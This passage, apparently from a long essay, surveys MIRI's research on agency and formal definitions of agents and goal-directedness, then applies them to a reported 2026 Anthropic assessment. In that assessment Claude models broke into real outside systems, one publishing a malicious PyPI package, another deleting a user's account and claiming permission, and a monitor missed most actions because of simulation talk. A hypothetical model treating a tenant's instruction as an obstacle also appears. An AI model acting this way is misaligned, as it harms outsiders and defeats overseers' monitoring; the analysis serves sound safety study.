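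Gillen started with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and how they influence one another. The agent could replace part of the diagram with something more detailed without changing the variables in its goal. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. The two worked through a few examples and changed the design, and found that the agent now had to model its own future planning. This led them to problems that MIRI had worked on years earlier, such as how an agent can reason about a more capable one without simulating it. Gillen's findings weren't new to anyone else, but he now understood much better why the earlier researchers had worked on these problems.

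Flaws had usually seemed small and easy to patch until he made a version of the problem small enough to work through on paper. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's requirement that terms should compile, since an agent that can "learn about the world and keep its goal" sounds sensible in English.

Hebbar also disagreed with Kwa. He thought the right intuition could make a problem concrete enough to work on, even though you couldn't pass that intuition on to anyone else. This view fits Soares's comparison with Faraday. It would also explain why Kwa found his teammates' intuitions "dumb or inscrutable" when they tried to share them. Kwa replied to Gillen that people learning a skill should probably succeed at least half the time, and that the team had succeeded far less often.

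Gillen agreed that the project had failed if the standard was solving any part of alignment. Barnett also called it a failure, though he thought he had become much better at seeing why other people's proposals would fail. The year is weak evidence about whether Soares's method can work, because most of the team had little research experience and he kept most of his detailed ideas secret from them. It is better evidence that the method is hard to teach. Soares and Yudkowsky might have a skill that few others can learn, but a field that expects to succeed within a few years needs more than two people who have it.

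### Are there deep principles to find?

Kwa came to doubt that a lack of this kind of work was holding up alignment research. He compared the field to biology in the 1940s and 1950s, when John von Neumann worked out from theory that heredity must be digital but didn't get much further. Researchers who had X-ray images of DNA worked out its structure.

A commenter who had studied neuroscience replied that theory had done more than this. In 1944 Erwin Schrödinger had argued that the molecule of heredity must be stable, like a crystal, but without a repeating pattern, so that it could carry information. Francis Crick and James Watson both credited him with guiding their search. The commenter thought that neuroscientists had learned very little about how brains work from a century of increasingly detailed data, because they had no theory for deciding which details mattered. The commenter wrote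 of watching intelligent systems at work, "I sense deep principles", but admitted that this was a hunch and hard to justify.

The history of DNA partly supports both of them. Schrödinger's argument suggested what sort of molecule to look for, although another commenter pointed out that DNA inside a cell isn't really a crystal. But nobody could have deduced the double helix from Schrödinger's argument. Kwa partly agreed, and suggested that young sciences are short of theory while mature ones are short of data and engineering.

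The analogy is also weaker than it looks. Biologists already knew that offspring resemble their parents, so they knew a theory of heredity had something to explain. Researchers don't yet know whether bacteria, cats, companies and neural networks have enough in common for a theory of agency to cover them all.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, also expected to find general principles, but he wanted to find them partly by building things. In *The Plan* (2021), the first step towards aligned AI is to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency", and the next is to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, although he expected human-level AI in perhaps ten to fifteen years.

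Wentworth used "confusion" to mean that researchers didn't know which questions to ask about agency, which approximations work, what they could safely ignore, or how to divide the problem up. People who put satellites into orbit know these things about their own problem, and they can be fairly confident that what they know will also apply to the next launch. One of Wentworth's test questions was whether an *E. coli* bacterium is an agent and, if so, what it believes about the world and what its goals are. Another was how to identify the agents in any physical system.

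Wentworth recommended choosing a confusing concept and trying to build something that reliably uses it. Failed attempts to build amplifiers had given physicists their first decent understanding of semiconductors. He wanted to build a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would find the high-level concepts in a trained network or a simulated world and present them in a standard form. A researcher could then measure whether a network has a concept of a tree, or whether "agent" is a natural way to divide up a simulation.

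This gives Wentworth a better test of success than Yudkowsky's. Wentworth wrote that if a theory doesn't work in practice, "then we're still confused", however clear it seems to its inventors. A device that worked on one kind of network but failed on another would show that something was wrong with the theory, even if nobody still felt puzzled.

Wentworth thought MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions, because it had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees. For example, MIRI had studied agents that choose actions by searching for proofs, like the one in the five-and-ten problem. Someone who wanted to understand how a bacterium makes decisions would not start with such agents. MIRI had also studied agents that build copies of themselves, and had asked what each could prove about its successor. An agent that copies itself looked to Wentworth like a simple model of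 evolution, in which one could let the copies differ slightly and compare the result with what biologists observe.

Wentworth's plan resembles executable philosophy. He also thought the difficulty lay in people's thinking, wanted concepts that someone can compute with, and was unusually optimistic about an old problem. But *The Plan* doesn't mention free will or dissolving questions, and it responds to MIRI's research on agents. He may have picked up the attitude from Yudkowsky's essays, as many LessWrong readers did, or from physics and engineering, which supply most of his examples. He expected the field to have a workable set of questions and tools within about five years (by around the end of 2026). He published an update to the plan each December from 2022 to 2024.

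### Doubts from a funder

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, explained why he doubted that MIRI's theoretical programme would help. The programme aimed to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Dewey thought the best argument for it was that people who don't really know what they are doing will make many mistakes, and that even small mistakes in a very advanced AI could be catastrophic. He accepted most of this argument, and he agreed with MIRI about most of the flaws in existing formal theories, such as causal decision theory.

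But Dewey couldn't find any case of someone using a complete formal description of this kind to design or fix a real AI system. Very few AI researchers outside MIRI thought the approach was promising, and some of the doubters took the dangers seriously. Considering the programme on its own, he estimated about a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if the theory became highly mature. He then halved this to 10%, because he thought the theory might be unnecessary if AI systems could instead be trained to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people in unfamiliar situations.

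Dewey didn't think a lack of supporters always counts against an idea. Although few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, because a small number who had studied it seriously had persuaded him. He knew of no comparable experts on AI who would vouch for the rest of the programme.

Soares replied that MIRI hoped its theory would help the way probability theory had helped machine learning, and didn't expect each piece of it to prevent a particular failure. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text. The decision seemed minor, but it has been a major source of security flaws ever since.

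This reply explains why the theory might matter, but it doesn't answer Dewey's doubt about whether anyone could apply it. So far he has mostly been right about that. The strongest AI systems are neural networks trained largely on human-written text, and nobody designs them from a formal account of an ideal agent. Soares had anticipated this in 2018, when he wrote that people could reach very capable AI by trial and error without understanding optimization, much as evolution had. So the lack of applications counts against the programme's usefulness, but not against Soares's claim that people would be safer if they understood what they were building. It also doesn't show that training on human reasoning is enough to make an AI safe, which was the more hopeful part of Dewey's view.

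Dewey still recommended funding MIRI's programme at about its existing size, because hardly anyone else would be working on it if it turned out to matter more than it seemed to.

### MIRI stops waiting for an answer

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their research plans over the next few years. In 2017 they added a line of research in which engineers built software to test their intuitions. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Kwa's year with Soares came later, while MIRI was still looking for a better approach.

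In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. After the release of ChatGPT, the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed with the change and argued that MIRI was best placed to contribute through research over the longer term.

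The researchers who worked most directly on agency left MIRI at the end of June 2024. They included Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Abram Demski. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected its work to produce significant results soon enough. In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and was going back to his research anyway. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, someone who was helping the former team wrote that a new organisation had applied for money for several of its members but had received relatively little.

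Kwa had planned to move to problems with faster feedback, such as finding out what happens inside neural networks. Gillen planned to keep working on what Kwa called the "conceptually fucked" problems, because so few others were working on them.

Soares and Yudkowsky turned to warning the public. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. By the end of that year, MIRI had communications and governance teams and was doing only "a small amount" of technical alignment research of its own (MIRI, 2025). In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily AI news service and reported that MIRI had called in a newspaper article for the United States to lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. That autumn, MIRI was publishing policy memos, including one on whether a company or government could simply switch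 off a rogue AI agent.

Soares and Yudkowsky may still think that questions about agency have answers, since MIRI's stated reason for giving up the work was a lack of time. But the method was supposed to produce answers within years or decades, and by 2024 MIRI had been working on alignment for about two decades. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, both men think that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather people first became smarter, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and then worked on the problem.

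## Has the question of what counts as an agent been dissolved?

While MIRI was losing confidence in its work on agency, researchers elsewhere, many of them at Google DeepMind, published definitions of an agent that a computer can apply to at least some simple systems. A thermostat is a good case for comparing these definitions, because people hesitate to call it an agent but still say it tries to keep a room warm. If somebody asks whether a thermostat is an agent, you can answer yes or no, replace the question with one that is easier to settle, or dissolve it in Yudkowsky's sense by explaining why people hesitate over thermostats but not over stones.

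### Two ways to predict a thermostat

Daniel Dennett thought that people use different strategies to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, they rely on the laws of physics and what they know about how the thing is made. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and expect it to do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain why different things suit different stances. You could say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, but you would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it's easier to use Newton's laws. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is easier to describe as wanting to win, even though it reacts to each position without searching ahead. That description is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical one is a huge list of apparently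 arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is on what they call the knife edge, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

Dennett's approach replaces "Is it an agent?" with "Does it help to treat it as one?" A critic can say that the second question is only about convenient ways of talking, and that a thermostat is really just a mechanism even if it helps to treat it as an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is good evidence that they really are agents. Christian List's defence of free will similarly depends on inferring what exists from what explains behaviour well.

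*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting a system's behaviour isn't the same as finding the mechanism behind it. Somebody who treats a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees will predict its behaviour very well until a visitor puts a lamp beside it. The room then goes cold, because the thermostat responds to the temperature of its own sensor, which the lamp has warmed. The intentional stance can explain this afterwards by saying that the thermostat falsely believed the room was warm, but only someone who knew about the sensor would have predicted it.

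### Putting a number on the stances

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches what a system does and compares two kinds of model. One treats the system as a device that responds to inputs in a fixed way, and the other as an agent that mostly picks the best action for some goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

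This made-up example uses a simplified version of their formulas. An observer takes 20 readings from a thermostat. In ten, the room is too cold and the heater is on, and in the other ten, the room is too warm and the heater is off.

On the device model, the thermostat has one fixed chance of heating when the room is cold and another when it's warm, and the observer doesn't know either chance beforehand. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of ten identical responses to cold is 1/11. The same is true for warmth, so the probability of all 20 responses is 1/121. On the agent model, the only unknown chance is that of making a mistake. If the goal is to keep the room at its setting, the probability of 20 right actions in a row is 1/21. But the observer also has to guess the goal. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and the other two are to make the room as hot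 or as cold as possible. Those two fit the readings so badly that they add almost nothing, so the total for the agent model is about a third of 1/21, or 1/63.

With even prior odds, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is (1/63) / (1/63 + 1/121), or 0.66. A second observer who considered three more goals, all of which fit badly, would get 1/126 for the agent model and a probability of 0.49, even though both observers have seen the same readings. They are like two sorters who weigh a blegg's features differently and so get different values for the central unit.

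Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative for this reason. They tested it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device model fit its movement much better than the agent model did. The agent model fit better when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. For a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, they calculated a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, though neither model predicted its movement well.

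Of all the formal proposals, this one comes nearest to explaining why people ask the question. If people mentally compare the two kinds of model, they should feel sure about stones and Go programs and hesitate over thermostats, where the odds are close to even. The proposal also fits Byrnes's idea that things seem alive when their movements are surprising but where they end up isn't, since an agent model predicts such behaviour well and a device model predicts it badly. But the calculation uses an artificial observer, and Orseau and colleagues say it would be informative to find out how far their results match human judgements. Until someone does, the proposal offers a plausible explanation of how the confusion could arise, but no evidence about people.

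### What if the heater cooled?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise the comparison of models for considering only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water very well, so an observer who only watches the rock may conclude that stopping the water is its goal. They also point out that when a system has very few possible behaviours, a description of its goal can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.

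"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers cared more about price, so it is an agent.

Suppose an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, so the room keeps getting colder. By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think it's an important insight that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever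 made them, though it may seem like cheating to count a process that includes engineers. They also say that for most systems that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished program, which no longer learns, generally isn't.

A language model in charge of the heating might pass the test on its own, even after its training had ended, because it could read in its log that the room cools whenever the heater is on, and turn the heater off.

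Kenton and colleagues also give algorithms that use the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. This is about as close as anyone has come to the program some alignment researchers hoped for, one that would list the agents in a given system. It also avoids the trouble with counterfactuals that an agent has when it reasons about its own output, because the experimenter is outside the system and can actually alter the heater. The weak point is that before the algorithms can find any agents, a person has to choose the variables and specify which describe events and which describe the rules that connect events.

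### How much of a goal does it have?

The test with the altered heater gives a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea of prediction to define goal-directedness as a matter of degree. On this definition, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal predicts its actions better than random guessing does. The system need not pursue the goal perfectly. For each level of success, the method finds the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then uses the level whose behaviour best predicts the system's actions.

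Their own example is a mouse looking for cheese, but the arithmetic is the same for a thermostat. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, the heater is either on or off, and a wrong choice is equally bad in both cases. If the thermostat makes the right choice with probability p, its score is

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

For p = 0.8 this is −0.50 + 0.69, or 0.19. The table also gives scores for a different goal, making the room as hot as possible.

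| Thermostat | Score for keeping the room at its setting | Score for making the room hot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always right | 0.69 | 0 |
| right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| switches at random | 0 | 0 |
| stuck with the heater on | 0 | 0.69 |
| wired backwards | 0.69 | 0 |

The last row looks odd. A thermostat that heats a warm room and never heats a cold one gets full marks for keeping the room at its setting. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. (They mention that one could give such a system a negative score.)

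The stuck thermostat is a bigger problem, since it gets the maximum score for a goal that nobody would say it has. Any system that always gives the same response to the same input will get the maximum score for *some* goal if the list of candidates is long enough, and "produce exactly these outputs" is always a candidate. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. Someone has to choose what to measure, such as the temperature of the room, and a goal that nobody thought to measure won't show up. They recommend treating a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but not a low score as evidence of its absence.

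Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. A thermostat's goal might be a room at 20 degrees or a sensor at 20 degrees. The lamp distinguishes these two goals, since they require different actions when it is on. But there are always other descriptions that the experiments so far don't distinguish. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because one still has to say which goal an internal state represents.

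No measurement will produce a unique goal, but it seems too strong to conclude that nothing objective is left. Once someone has specified the goal and the situations, anyone who does the calculation will get 0.69 for the working thermostat and 0 for the stuck one.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make this kind of specification part of the concept of agency. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice made beforehand, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

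One could draw the thermostat's boundary around the sensor and switch, or include the heater. One could say that either the thermostat or the cold air turns the heater on, depending on which variables are in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so, unless one adds a principle that rules out trivial goals. A working thermostat is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the *rule* that connects temperature to output.

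Abel and colleagues offer no formal proof and leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, but for most people with a reason to ask, they don't seem arbitrary. A tenant with a cold flat wants to know whether to replace the thermostat or the boiler, so the tenant draws the boundary between them. "Is it an agent?" is then a disguised query, like asking which bin a blegg belongs in, and the asker's purpose determines the frame.

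If that is right, "Is it an agent?" is incomplete in the same way as "Is it moving?" A passenger on a train is moving relative to the track but not the seat, and hardly anyone who understands this still asks whether the passenger is *really* moving. Perhaps people could get used to frames for agency too. But Abel and colleagues don't explain why the question seemed answerable without a frame, so they have replaced it more than dissolved it.

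### Looking inside

Some recent work stipulates an answer. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists five elements, among them standing intent and some way of appraising what is significant, and counts a system as an agent only if all five are at least partly present. Albert and Barry should have defined "sound" in the same way. The definition works well for reading that paper, but someone who wondered whether a thermostat is an agent will now wonder whether its temperature setting counts as standing intent.

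Other researchers look at the mechanisms that produce behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticises existing definitions for starting from what a system can do, because very different processes can produce the same performance. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues study both behaviour and mechanism. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate small mazes to a goal square, and then trained probes, which are simple programs designed to extract information from the model's internal activity.

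When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. One could say that the model had come to want keys a little, but it may just have found them distracting, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

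The probes recovered a rough map of the maze from inside the model, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, even where they weren't the best moves in the real maze. This helps to distinguish a system that pursues a goal with a poor picture of the world from one that isn't pursuing it at all, which a score based only on behaviour can't do. Arghal and colleagues describe what the model represents and how that relates to what it does, but don't use the result to decide whether it is really an agent.

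### Wanting, as seen from outside

Nate Soares, by contrast, proposed a sense of "wanting" in 2023 that deliberately ignores mechanism. In what he calls the behaviorist sense, an AI wants an outcome if it keeps reorienting towards it whatever obstacles it meets. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to say it does, without claiming to know what was going on inside it.

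A thermostat wants very little by this standard. It keeps the heater on for longer if you open a window, but it does nothing if you unplug the heater.

Soares was replying to the argument that language models had turned out not to want much, so people who had predicted dangerous agents should change their minds. He said that the models were also bad at long, difficult projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. Long plans keep running into obstacles, so a system that succeeds at them has to be good at getting around obstacles and returning to its target. He added that the target needn't be the one its makers intended.

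The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares's definition covers both systems that people can easily redirect and systems that they can't, while the arguments that AI is dangerous need the second kind. Suppose a system is very good at answering "Which action would best achieve X?", and somebody asks it again after every setback and carries out the answers. Together, the person and the system will keep reorienting towards X. But if the person starts asking about Y, they will reorient towards Y just as readily.

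A defender of Soares replied that no one can write out a full plan for a complicated project in advance, so something has to keep thinking as events unfold. Another reader answered that one can ask a system for the best next action at each point, so the need for ongoing thinking doesn't show that the system has any lasting goal.

The difference would matter even for a heating system. Imagine two language models that each keep a flat at 20 degrees. Both close the windows, call a plumber when the boiler fails, and move the lamp away from the sensor. Judging by their behaviour so far, they want the same thing equally strongly. Then the tenant tells them to let the flat cool to 16. One model turns the heating down, because it was following instructions all along. The other treats the tenant as an obstacle, like the open windows. Soares could correctly say that this new behaviour reveals which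 model wanted 20 degrees, but that would not have helped the tenant predict it. Predicting it requires knowing how each model produces its behaviour, or at least having tested it on that kind of obstacle.

Another of Soares's readers mentioned that a chess program plans far ahead and gets around everything its opponent does, but won't stop anybody from tipping over the board. So "Does it want to win?" splits into questions about which obstacles the program can deal with and which it ignores. Soares's definition is probably most useful for replacing a question about inner desire with a list of experiments, as long as nobody then treats the results as a single quantity called wanting.

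### Did the model mean harm?

By 2026 people had an urgent reason to ask such questions about real systems. In September, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. Each model was doing an exercise that required breaking into a fictional company's machine and finding a hidden piece of text. It was told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and it did. What follows only illustrates how one might apply the method to Anthropic's findings, since Anthropic wasn't trying to dissolve a philosophical question.

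In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programs get their components. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. It couldn't find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, so it used a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the details of the company's users and deleted one user's account.

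Both models clearly wanted to finish the exercise, in Soares's sense of the word. Whether they meant harm is harder to answer, but that question breaks into narrower ones that the researchers could investigate. They investigated these partly by editing the record of what had happened, letting the model continue from that point, and seeing what changed.

| Narrower question | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
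| --- | --- | --- |
| Did it try to conceal what it did? | no sign of it | no sign of it |
| Did it pursue goals beyond the exercise? | no sign of it | no sign of it |
| Did it say the target was real? | rarely; it usually called everything a simulation | yes, in 89% of answers |
| Did it discount evidence? | yes, heavily | it accepted that the company was real, but hardly ever questioned its permission |
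| Did it say it had permission? | it treated the systems as part of the exercise | yes, in 75% of answers, until the researchers asked who had given it |
| What reliably stopped it? | a plain statement that the system was on the live internet stopped the planned upload | a firm note that access was prohibited |

The finding about evidence comes from comparing Mythos 5 with separate copies of itself. Researchers showed the copies each result that the original had seen, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the original clearly recognised the result as real for only 1% of its actions.

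Kenton and colleagues' test helps assess the most alarming reading, that the model was trying to hurt outsiders. If real damage had been its aim, it should have been less likely to upload the malicious package when the targets looked fake. But when rerun from just before it committed to the package, it went ahead roughly 45% of the time, whether the researchers had added signs that the internet was real, added signs that it was fake, or left the record unchanged. When they stated that the system was live, it abandoned that upload, and in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A system aiming to harm real people would have done the reverse. The behavior looks much more like recklessness than malice, and Anthropic also describes it as recklessness.

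It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote about being in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the cases in July, when the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation. By September it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude *said* it believed. When Mythos 5 was shown signs that the internet was real, the rate at which it wrote that this might be so, just before it committed itself to the package, rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers called the question a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for reading its internal activity sometimes suggested that it registered the internet as real while writing that the internet was simulated,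 but those tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic calls the result inconclusive.

Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about questions such as "What does it mean for a model to hold a belief?" People usually say what they believe and act on it, so one word covers the saying, the acting and whatever goes on inside. In Mythos 5 these did not match. Perhaps there is no further fact about which of them was the real belief, and the question may only seem open because of a central unit. But it's too early to say that nothing is left to find. Unlike the worker who has checked everything about a blegg, the researchers can't yet read the model's internal states reliably, and with a better tool they might find one state that explains both what it wrote and what it did.

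Some practical decisions, such as what to show a monitor, don't have to wait for that. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, read the record of the incident, including Mythos 5's reasoning, and flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation persuaded it that no one was getting hurt. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results.
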